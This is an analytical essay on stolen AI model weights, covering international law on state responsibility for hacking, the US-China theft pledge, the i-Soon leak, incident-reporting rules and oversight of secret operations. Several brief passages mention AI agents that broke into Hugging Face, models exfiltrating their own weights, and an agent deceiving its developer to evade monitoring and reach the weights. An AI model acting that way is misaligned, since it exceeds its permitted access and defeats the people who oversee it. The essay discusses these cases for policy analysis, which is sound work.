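But even a perfect match identifies only the holder. The company running the model might have stolen it, bought it from a criminal, received it from an intelligence service or downloaded it after somebody else leaked it. To find out which, investigators would need the company's payment records and messages, and evidence of when it first had the file. A match might persuade a judge to order the company to hand these over, if the company were within the court's jurisdiction.

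## When a government answers for a theft it tolerated

Investigators may be able to show that a foreign company is running stolen weights but not know whether its government ordered the theft, chose to ignore it or never heard of it. Policymakers and lawyers classify these cases differently, and a government can deserve blame without having broken international law.

### From ignorance to orders

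Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, complained that investigators insist on finding the attacking machine before they consider which country was behind it. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, argued that policymakers often need to know "who is to blame?" more than "who did it?", and that nations should answer for major attacks by their citizens or from their territory. He set out ten degrees of involvement, which he called a spectrum of state responsibility. Applied to a theft of weights, they look like this:

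| Level | Healey's name | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State-prohibited | Helps to stop the theft |
| 2 | State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Tries to stop it but lacks the means |
| 3 | State-ignored | Knows about it and chooses not to act |
| 4 | State-encouraged | Encourages such thefts as a policy, but leaves the thieves in control |
| 5 | State-shaped | Gives the thieves some support, such as tools |
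| 6 | State-coordinated | Suggests details, such as the target or the timing |
| 7 | State-ordered | Tells outsiders to carry out the theft |
| 8 | State-rogue-conducted | Has hackers of its own who do it without permission |
| 9 | State-executed | Uses its own hackers, under orders |
| 10 | State-integrated | Uses its own hackers and outsiders together |

The scale has no separate level for a government that doesn't know about the theft. Such a government belongs at level 1 or 2 if it helps once told, and at level 3 if it doesn't. Payment is also hard to place. A ministry's promise of money for a particular file suggests level 7, while a general subsidy to a company that also steals may be no more than level 5.

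Blaming the country an attack came from can be a mistake. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and no one has shown that the US government knew about it. A strict version of Healey's rule would still have held the US government responsible.

*Cyber Mercenaries* (Maurer, 2018) describes three broader types of relationship between states and hackers. In delegation, a state assigns tasks to hackers under its effective control, as the United States does with its contractors. In orchestration, it gives money or practical help to hackers who share its aims, as Iran did with students. "Sanctioning", the loosest type, here means permitting hackers' activity, not punishing it. Maurer finds it mostly in the former Soviet Union, where skilled people lacked jobs and the authorities tolerated criminals who attacked only foreigners.

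In *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, a review of Maurer's book, Weber (2018) reports that Maurer thinks China has moved through all three types, from sanctioning under Jiang Zemin to delegation under Xi Jinping. If that is right, hackers who steal an American model for China today are more likely to have a formal arrangement with the state than such hackers were in 2000. That could affect an investigator's starting odds, but it isn't evidence about any particular theft.

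Mannan (2020) notes in *Projecting Power* that governments use outsiders partly to escape international law and deny involvement. Maurer points out that loose control also carries risks for the state, because the hackers may escalate a conflict or spread dangerous tools. The second risk would be serious with model weights, because a government that let a company's staff keep a stolen frontier model could not be sure that they wouldn't sell a copy.

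### The rules on state responsibility

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept that they must. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act or a failure to act only if that conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes to another state.

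A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army, ministries and intelligence services (Article 4). It is responsible even when an officer disobeys orders, provided the officer was acting in an official capacity. So Healey's level 8 usually counts as the state's conduct, though it might not if an officer stole weights at home to sell to a friend.

A state also answers for companies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority (Article 5), such as a private firm that runs a prison. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, but a duty to help when asked is different from authority to act for the state. Nor does the law show that the state asked a particular company for help. American officials often cite it as a reason to treat any Chinese company as an arm of the government. The law is still a good reason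 for a developer to be careful about its suppliers.

Most arguments about hired hackers concern Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set a demanding test for control in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting the Contra rebels. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contras and helped to choose their targets. The court did not attribute the Contras' abuses to the United States, because nobody had shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. But the court held the United States responsible for its own unlawful acts, which included arming and training the rebels.

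In a 2007 case about the Bosnian genocide, the ICJ confirmed that a state must have controlled or instructed each operation to be responsible for it. The court rejected the looser test of "overall control" that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had applied to organised armed groups. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, concludes that a state is not responsible for hackers under Article 8 merely because it suggests targets, gives them money or tolerates them. Level 7 on Healey's scale therefore meets the test, but levels 3 to 6 usually do not.

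A state also becomes responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own (Article 11). The ICJ found no proof that the militants who seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 had initially acted for Iran. But it held that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities decided to continue it. A government secretly holding a stolen model would have good reason not to acknowledge the theft.

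Some lawyers want to lower the bar for attributing hacking to a state. States used to have some control over the groups that fought for them because they were the main source of those groups' tanks and heavy weapons, but hackers can buy their tools cheaply from one another. Chatham House thinks states are unlikely to agree on new rules for many years, and that it is more useful to hold them responsible for sheltering hackers. A lower bar would also make it easier to accuse a government by mistake, because it could be held responsible for every crime by a firm it had once hired.

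### Due diligence, from sea mines to networks

The duty not to shelter wrongdoers comes mainly from the ICJ's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The court held Albania responsible without deciding who had laid the mines. It found that Albania, which kept a close watch on the strait, must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

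The judges did not assume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters. But Britain could hardly investigate on Albanian soil, so the judges accepted indirect evidence of knowledge, as long as it left no room for reasonable doubt.

*A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes the state where thieves operate as a "response proxy", a party the victim can act against when nobody can reach the real culprit. To hold that state responsible, a government whose developer had lost its weights would have to show where the thieves worked and what the local authorities knew, but not exactly who the thieves were.

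In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for conduct online, one of which is that states "should not knowingly allow" anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. Most states that have published a legal position consider due diligence, the corresponding legal duty, binding online, as do the European Union and the African Union. According to Chatham House, the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand don't accept that it is customary law. New Zealand's position, in the Cyber Policy Portal database, is that it "is not settled" whether the norm reflects a binding duty.

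The doubters can point out that the experts wrote "should" rather than "must", and that few states have behaved as if they were bound. They also have a practical concern, since much hacking passes through hijacked machines in well-connected countries such as the United States, and a broad duty might oblige their governments to monitor private networks or face retaliation for what they missed. Supporters answer that the duty requires only reasonable efforts, within a state's means. But they haven't agreed on whether the duty applies only when a government knows about the hacking or also when it ought to have known, or on whether a government must prevent attacks as well as stop them.

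### Whether espionage is unlawful at all

Even a binding duty would cover only acts that violate another state's rights, and copying a company's file may not. Such copying is a crime in most countries, but no treaty generally forbids governments from spying on each other in peacetime. The European think tank interface quotes a description of national security espionage as "an implicitly, if begrudgingly, accepted state practice".

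Other rules fit a theft of weights badly. The ban on the use of force does not apply, because nothing is damaged. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs requires coercion, and secretly copying weights doesn't force anyone to do anything. Members of the World Trade Organization must protect trade secrets. Some lawyers argue that this forbids stealing them abroad, but the duty is usually read as requiring each country to protect them only at home.

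Sovereignty is the most promising argument, though states disagree about it too. France holds that a state's intrusion into French computer systems can violate French sovereignty. Britain has denied that a separate rule of this kind exists online. New Zealand takes a middle position that considers the scale of an operation's effects, its purpose and the nature of its target. Under that test, stealing a frontier model is more likely to count as a violation than stealing an email, but the developer's systems would still be working, and most of the harm would depend on what the thief did later.

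### An invented case

Suppose engineers at Halden, an AI company in Country B, break into a developer in Country A and spend 18 days copying its weights. Country B's security service reads Halden's internal messages and learns of the theft a week after the copying ends. An officer writes a report, but a superior decides that the model would be useful to the country, and nobody acts on it.

Under the 2001 articles, the theft itself is not attributable to Country B. The engineers are not officials, and no law gives Halden governmental authority. Nobody instructed or controlled the engineers, and they don't know that the service has found out. Country B has not acknowledged the theft, so it has not adopted it.

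The service's decision to do nothing, by contrast, is Country B's own conduct, because the service is an organ of the state. The remaining question is whether Country B had a duty to act. It knew about the theft and could have seized Halden's disks. But Country B might deny that due diligence binds it, or that the theft violated any right of Country A. It might also argue that the theft was over before the service heard of it, so there was nothing left to stop. Country A could reply that the harm continues for as long as Halden runs the model. It would probably struggle to establish a breach, even though most governments would call Country B's behaviour disgraceful.

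Small changes in the facts would change this answer:

| What if... | Likely result |
|---|---|
| the service had told the engineers which file to take? | The theft is attributable to Country B |
| one of the engineers was a serving intelligence officer on assignment? | That officer's part is attributable |
| the service had given Halden money and hacking tools, but Halden chose the target? | The theft is probably not attributable, though the support might itself be unlawful |
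| the service bought a copy of the weights afterwards? | The theft is not attributable; the purchase is Country B's own act, but perhaps not an unlawful one |
| the government publicly praised the theft and protected Halden's copy as a national asset? | Country B may have adopted the theft |
| the service had found out on the third day and could have cut the connection? | This is the best due diligence claim, if the duty is binding and the theft violated Country A's rights |
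| Country A had sent its logs to Country B and asked for help, and Country B had refused? | Country B could no longer deny that it knew, but the other doubts remain |

Country A would probably not know most of these facts unless it intercepted the officer's report or recruited somebody who had read it. The location of the stolen file might help. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, a legal exercise published by a NATO-accredited research centre, hackers steal vaccine research that ends up at another state's health ministry, and their methods match earlier operations by that state's intelligence service. The fictional investigators still conclude only that the state is the "most probable" culprit, and a ministry could have bought the data from a criminal.

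### Testing "awareness"

The September 2026 advisory on distillation describes the Chinese government's role in two ways. Its summary says that six companies extracted data from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". Later, NSA, CISA and FBI write that China's AI sector turned to distillation as a strategy, "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". The second charge is weaker, because an official could know that the industry relied on distillation without knowing that anyone had used fraudulent accounts at Anthropic.

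Either way, awareness is Healey's level 3 at most, and even that level requires that the government was unwilling to act. Direction is a much greater degree of involvement, because a government that directs hackers changes what they do. These companies might have done exactly the same if Beijing had been unaware.

Due diligence is the better fit, and one accusation in the advisory would support it. The agencies accuse Moonshot of using large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic had publicly accused Moonshot of distillation that February, and the White House had condemned such campaigns in April. If the agencies are right, Moonshot continued distilling after the Chinese government had ample notice. This suggests that the government could have asked Moonshot about it, and either did not ask or was not concerned by the answers.

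But knowledge that is merely "likely" would not satisfy the standard of proof in the Corfu Channel case. There is also no obvious rule that the United States could accuse China of letting others break, since distillation mostly violates companies' terms of use. China's commerce ministry called the accusation "without legal basis" (in National Law Review's translation), and it may well be right under international law. The United States also denies that due diligence is binding, so it could not easily accuse China of violating it.

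To show that a state was responsible for the campaigns and not just aware of them, the agencies would need proof that, for example, a ministry ordered the distillation of a particular model or a security service ran the resellers that supplied the accounts. They would also have to identify a rule that the campaigns broke. Identifying one would be somewhat easier after a theft of weights, because the thief would have entered a private system, and in France's view a state that did this could violate sovereignty.

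### The 2015 pledge

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that the US and Chinese governments would not "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets to give their companies a commercial advantage. This was a political promise rather than a treaty, so breaking it would not by itself violate international law.

"Knowingly support" requires less than effective control. A ministry that gave Halden tools or paid for the theft would probably have broken the promise even if Halden had chosen the target. A ministry that only knew about the theft would not have broken it, at least on an ordinary reading, because doing nothing is not support. The promise also depends on purpose, so it doesn't cover stealing a model for the army or a spy agency, and a government could always claim that this was why it wanted the weights. It might not cover an employee who carried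 the weights out on a disk either.

The pledge may have had some effect. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by the Chinese groups it followed had fallen sharply, although the fall began before the pledge. Weber credits an earlier American indictment of five Chinese army officers with reducing the spying. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers, alleging that they had worked with a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, and Washington accused Beijing of breaking its pledge. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), on Xi's September meeting with Donald Trump, mentions no new pledge about theft.

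### What the i-Soon files revealed

The best public evidence of how Chinese officials deal with hired hackers is a leak from i-Soon, a Shanghai security company. In February 2024 somebody posted hundreds of its internal files on GitHub, including contracts, sales material and staff chats. Many of the company's customers were police and state security offices. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, which is good evidence that the files were real.

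In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. Prosecutors say i-Soon dealt with at least 43 security and police bureaus and billed them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. They say bureaus sometimes requested a particular hack, and sometimes i-Soon hacked first and then looked for a bureau to buy the data. The defendants are in China, so an American court will probably never test these claims.

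If the prosecutors are right, the same company worked at two levels of Healey's scale. The hacks a bureau requested would meet the test of instructions. Those the company carried out in the hope of selling the data probably wouldn't, although a state that regularly buys stolen data encourages more theft. Showing that a thief has government customers is therefore not enough to attribute a particular theft to the government. Investigators need an order, contract or message about that target from before the theft. Prosecutors in the Ding case also lost the link to Beijing over dates, but they had to prove what the thief intended, whereas international law is concerned with what the government did.

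The U.S. Treasury sanctioned Zhou Shuai and his company, Shanghai Heiying, which had employed several hackers that the Treasury describes as backed by China. One was Yin Kecheng, whom the Treasury had already sanctioned over the hack of its own systems. A government that wanted a deniable way to get a frontier model could go to such a company, which might already have stolen one in the hope of selling it.

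### What a victim state may do

A victim state can always protest, in public or in private. It can also expel diplomats, cancel talks or refuse visas. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion, and a state can use them without proving a legal breach. They are quick but usually have a modest effect.

Sanctions on the companies involved don't require a finding against their government either. Just Security doubts that the law behind the October 2026 sanctions on Linwei Ding's start-up fits distillation, because a model's answers may not be trade secrets. The law should fit a theft of weights much better, because closely guarded weights are almost certainly trade secrets.

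Accusing only companies does not stop a government from objecting. After the October sanctions, China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington "correct its erroneous practice" and said that China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press. Measures against a state are harder to justify than measures against companies. Freezing a central bank's reserves, for example, may violate the immunity that states owe one another's property.

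A state that wants to go that far must justify it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that is allowed because the other state broke the law first. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the other state comply rather than to punish it. Normally the victim must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. The United States, Britain and Japan are among the states that accept countermeasures against hacking, while China is more cautious. France and Switzerland think a breach of due diligence can also justify them.

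A countermeasure after a theft of weights might be to break into the thieves' computers and delete the file. This could be worth doing before they have made other copies. After that, it would accomplish little except to show them that somebody had found them.

A plea of necessity might justify the same operation without any finding that a state was responsible, because it allows a government to act against a grave and imminent danger when there is no other way to stop it. Deleting a stolen copy might qualify if criminals were about to use the model to shut down hospitals, but it would not qualify if the fear was only that a foreign laboratory would catch up with American companies.

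International institutions offer little help. The UN Security Council could condemn a state for sheltering hackers, but China and Russia can veto any resolution, as they did in 2022 with an American draft that described hacking by North Korea. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state accused of stealing weights is unlikely to agree. The victim might also have to reveal its intelligence in court. Chatham House reports that no state has explicitly called a hack a violation of international law when publicly blaming another state for it.

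In practice, the victim therefore decides for itself whether a state is responsible. Australia, for example, relies on its law enforcement and intelligence agencies and consults its partners before it attributes an unlawful operation to a state, according to its position in the CCDCOE collection. No court has to approve a countermeasure before a state takes it, but that state bears the risk of being wrong. If Country A wiped a government server in Country B and the thieves turned out to work for Country C, Country A would have broken international law and would owe Country B reparation.

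## Who must be told about a theft, and when

A government can respond to a theft only if it knows about it. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public or the FBI, and the break-in stayed secret until the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*, the hacker took details of the company's AI designs but did not reach the systems that held the code for its GPT models. Nobody is known to have taken any weights.

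OpenAI thought it did not need to tell outsiders because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data. That reasoning matches American data-breach laws, which mostly concern personal information. The company also saw no threat to national security, and Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI did not think the hacker was associated with a foreign government.

OpenAI therefore decided for itself whether a government had sponsored the hacker, and used that judgment to decide whom to tell. It may well have been right, but it has published no evidence, and the FBI could have investigated the hacker's contacts and payments in ways a company can't. A hacker with no link to a government during a break-in can also sell what they stole to one afterwards.

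OpenAI's guess that the intruder was a private individual reassured the company but worried some employees, who reasoned that if a private individual could get in, so could China, according to GZERO Media. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, wrote a memo to the board saying the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for sharing information outside the company. He says the memo contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies.

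### The duties as they stand

Several reporting rules now exist that did not apply to OpenAI in 2023. They differ most over whether a developer must report a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, a copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights qualifies only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The public cannot obtain the report through a records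 request, but from 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without company names. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same injury condition but a shorter deadline. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the developer 72 hours from when it reasonably believes an incident has happened. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

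The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did not include the injury condition. It listed unauthorised access to a model's weights among the reportable incidents, according to Mondaq. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the incident had to show an increased risk of serious harm, so the harm did not need to have happened. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with California's wording almost verbatim, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stronger terms back in, but the final act kept California's injury condition.

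The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Under the code's text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that has signed must report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of learning that its model was involved. Reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, even if nobody was hurt. The definition covers gaining access to the weights as well as moving them, and it includes a model copying itself.

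The developer sends this report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and sometimes to national authorities. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, says the criteria for a serious incident are unclear. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

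Since December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to notify investors publicly of any material cyber incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. The company must file the notice within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The duty applies even if no one was hurt. A theft would probably be material to a company that depends on one family of models for its revenue, while Google's parent, Alphabet, could argue that it was not. Private developers have no such duty. In 2025 the SEC collected comments on a petition to repeal the requirement (SEC, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, 2025).

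A 2022 federal law known as CIRCIA will also require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. In *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. The rule would cover a substantial loss of confidentiality even without any injury, and information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so a frontier developer would probably fall under it. However, Poireault (2026) reported in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that key details were still uncertain in late September.

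| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees | Does a theft without injury count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority if lives are in danger | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | No |
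| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority if lives are in danger | Anonymous yearly summary from 2028 | No |
| EU code, for companies that signed | Serious cybersecurity breach, including copying of weights | 5 days | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Nothing by default | Yes |
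| SEC rule, for listed companies | Cyber incident that is material to investors | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | SEC | The filing itself | Yes, if material |
| CIRCIA, expected in early 2027 | Substantial loss of confidentiality, among others | 72 hours | CISA | No individual reports | Probably |

If a listed developer that has signed the EU code discovered on Monday 1 March 2027 that somebody had copied its weights, and the CIRCIA rule was in force by then, it would have to tell CISA by Thursday and the AI Office by Saturday. If its managers decided on Monday 8 March that the loss was material, it would have to tell investors by Friday 12 March. It would not have to report the theft itself to California or New York. If criminals used the copy to attack a hospital in August and a patient died, the state deadlines would begin only when the developer learned that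 its model was involved.

### What the injury condition leaves out

On a literal reading, a theft isn't a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt. A foreign laboratory that used a stolen copy privately for research might injure nobody, and the two states would then never receive a report. Even if someone were hurt, the developer might never learn that its model was involved, because it would first have to recognise the stolen copy running on somebody else's computers. The 24-hour rule doesn't help much, because it applies when a critical safety incident puts lives in imminent danger.

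Both state laws also require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This applies even if no one is injured, so when a theft causes no injury, a developer could have to report an AI agent that tricked its way to the weights but not a foreign spy who did the same.

Developers can close part of the gap themselves by promising to report thefts. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework covering how they protect unreleased weights and respond to critical incidents, and both allow fines for breaking it. If a company promised in its framework to report any theft of weights within three days, the state could fine it for failing to do so. But a company that expected trouble could leave the promise out.

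Federal law could override both acts. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Both states can let developers meet their reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, though New York would still want copies of the reports. President Trump has issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would need Congress or the courts to override the acts. As far as the public record shows, neither had done so by early December 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the act conflicts with the administration's wish for a single federal law.

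A federal law need not be weaker. The framework that Anthropic proposed in June would make the copying of weights reportable in itself.

### Warning others without warning the thief

The best argument for prompt disclosure is that other companies can act on it, for example by checking a supplier they share with the victim. Outsiders may also have evidence that the victim lacks. If Hugging Face had not announced its break-in in July 2026, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect its own alerts to that intrusion.

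Disclosure also lets people judge the developer. Customers, investors and legislators know of no confirmed theft of weights from a leading developer, but they learned of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI 15 months after its staff did. If companies can keep break-ins and thefts secret, a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of good security.

A public announcement also has risks. It alerts the thief, who might have planned to keep the file on one server but now makes ten more copies, or uses the stolen model to train another with unrelated weights and then deletes the file. If the developer learned of the theft from an intelligence agency, the timing of the announcement alone might reveal which channel the agency was watching. An announcement that describes how the thief got in could help imitators if the developer has not yet fixed the weakness. Criminals would also learn that there was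 a copy to buy.

Mandatory publicity may also discourage companies from looking for thefts. Austin's *Whose data breach is it anyway?* cites a survey of 200 security specialists, 48 percent of whom had withheld at least one material incident from their own leadership within a year. The figure may be too high because a security vendor ran the survey, but an SEC filing depends on managers hearing about the incident. Fear of punishment can also encourage disclosure. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony, and he got three years' probation for trying to hide a breach.

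Most of the objections apply to a public announcement, and much less to a confidential report to one agency or a private warning to rival developers that describes the technique without naming the victim. A sensible order would be to tell the government within days, warn other targets as soon as they can act on the warning, and tell the public once the developer has fixed the security flaw or a copy of the weights has surfaced. Hugging Face did something similar when it announced its break-in but kept the list of stolen credentials private.

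If companies may delay disclosing a theft until they have fixed the security flaw, someone also has to keep the delay from becoming indefinite, as the SEC rule does. A company can delay its notice only if the attorney general tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay lasts up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it by up to 30 more and, in extraordinary circumstances, by up to another 60. Any delay beyond 120 days requires an SEC order. The weakness is that the attorney general also oversees the FBI, which may be the agency that wants the delay.

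Confidential reports carry risks, since an office that collects accounts of how weights were stolen or leaked would be a good target for future thieves. An American developer might also find that the US government wanted a theft kept secret while the EU code required a report within five days. The code lets companies redact information that other EU law protects, but it doesn't clearly cover a foreign government's request for secrecy.

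The two state laws, the EU code and the SEC rule do not require a developer to name a suspect. CIRCIA calls for identifying information about a suspect only if the company reasonably believes it knows who was responsible. A company can therefore report a theft of its weights without knowing who took them.

### When the victim's own government lets it continue

The government that should receive the report may already know about the theft. Suppose an American counter-intelligence team notices a contractor's account copying a two-terabyte model out of a developer's network at ten megabits per second. The team could cut the connection that day. But it would like to know who sponsored the theft, which is the hardest thing to establish, and a thief who thinks nobody is watching may lead investigators to the sponsor.

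The team calculates that the whole copy would take 18.5 days and decides to watch for a week. By then about 756 gigabytes would have left, or 38 percent of the file, which would be of little use without the rest. But if the thief had first compressed the model to a quarter of its size, the entire copy would be gone before the end of the fifth day. The team could reduce the risk by swapping in a damaged file, but only with the developer's help.

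Governments have taken similar risks with other crimes. In July 2021 the ransomware group REvil locked the files of hundreds of businesses through Kaseya, a software supplier. The FBI obtained the key to unlock them but withheld it for nearly three weeks to avoid alerting the group to a planned operation against it, the *Washington Post* later reported. REvil went offline before the operation began, so the delay achieved nothing. From 2009 the US firearms agency, the ATF, let suspected smugglers in Arizona buy about 2,000 guns, hoping to trace them to Mexican drug cartels. Agents lost track of many of the guns, and in December 2010 two were found where a border agent, Brian Terry, had been killed.

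Losing a model would be worse than losing a gun, because the thief can copy the model. The potential gain is also larger, since catching the sponsor could justify sanctions that a contractor's arrest would not. Letting a theft continue to identify the sponsor might be defensible if the agency could reliably stop the copy before it was complete and the developer had agreed. It would be much harder to defend if the agency had not told the developer and was relying on an estimate of the file's size to judge when to stop the copy.

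The reporting laws put duties on developers, not on the agency, so if the developer didn't know about the copying, nobody would have to report it. If the developer had agreed to leave the contractor's account open, it could argue that the access was no longer "unauthorized". Both state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, but the clause on stolen weights has no such exclusion. If the copy later hurt someone, the developer would probably still have to report it. New York's act also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, so the developer might blame the agency.

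Secretly tolerating a theft would also damage any later accusation. If Washington publicly blamed a foreign state and it then emerged that American officials had knowingly let the theft happen, allies would wonder what else Washington had kept from them. The foreign state would still be responsible for its part.

### Who could find out

The gun operation came to light because John Dodson, an ATF agent, took his concerns to Senator Charles Grassley's office. The Justice Department at first denied the allegation to Grassley in writing, then withdrew its letter ten months later. The House held the attorney general in contempt in 2012 for withholding documents, and the court fight over them lasted years. The department's inspector general published a critical report in September 2012. Few operations get this much scrutiny. This one got it after a death, and most of the records were not classified.

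Congressional committees would have difficulty overseeing the government's handling of a theft of weights. American law requires intelligence agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but an FBI criminal investigation may not count as one. Members also can't easily notice what an agency leaves out, and they usually can't publicly discuss what they learn.

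An inspector general can demand an agency's files without a lawsuit, and so is probably the best official route. But the heads of some agencies, including the CIA and the Justice Department, can stop an inquiry on national security grounds, provided they tell Congress. The president can also remove inspectors general, and Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025.

Courts can review an operation only if somebody brings a case, and a developer or a hospital could hardly sue over one it had never heard of. If it did sue, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and federal agencies are generally immune from claims over discretionary decisions. The thief's trial is more likely to expose the operation, because defence lawyers can demand evidence that agents had been watching, though prosecutors might drop the charges to avoid producing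 it.

California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish employees who blow the whistle to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. If a court finds that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to any employee who uses it.

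These protections cover only staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 defines such incidents more broadly here, to include a theft of weights that damages property, so more security staff probably qualify. But the employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. An engineer who discovered that an agency was letting somebody else's theft continue might be unable to show either. This part of the law does not protect employees who go to a newspaper. New York's final act has no whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Government employees can take classified concerns to an inspector general or an intelligence committee, but they risk prosecution if they take them to a reporter.

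Even so, reporters found both the 2023 break-in at OpenAI and the FBI's unused key. But reporters cannot demand documents and can publish only when someone talks. Outside researchers usually need an invitation, like the three who examined OpenAI's transcripts after the Hugging Face attack, and an agency running a secret operation would be unlikely to invite anyone.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

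The United States and China have agreed on a way to tell each other about AI incidents. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this announcement and a nearly identical sentence from China's State Council, which kept the term AI.

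Neither statement mentions theft. Asia Times (2026) had expected the protection of intellectual property to be near the top of the summit's agenda, but the announced channel has no stated link to it. The White House didn't specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would justify using it, according to the news site Arab48. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given two examples of the risks under discussion, AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups. A criminal gang's theft of weights might fit the second example, but a theft by either government would not. The Greek site InfoCom reports that the announcement also gave no start date and didn't say what each side would share.

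Specialists who spoke to Voice of America for *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had accidents in mind. Paul Triolo suggested one trigger for the channel might be an AI agent that gets into websites in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also thought each government would first need a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The two state laws would produce few reports of theft because of their injury condition, so Washington would depend mainly on CIRCIA or on voluntary reports from companies.

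Trump has shown little interest in sharing much. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters after the summit, according to CBS News, giving the United States' lead as his reason. Telling Beijing that an American model had been stolen would reveal a weakness and might start a race to find the copy.

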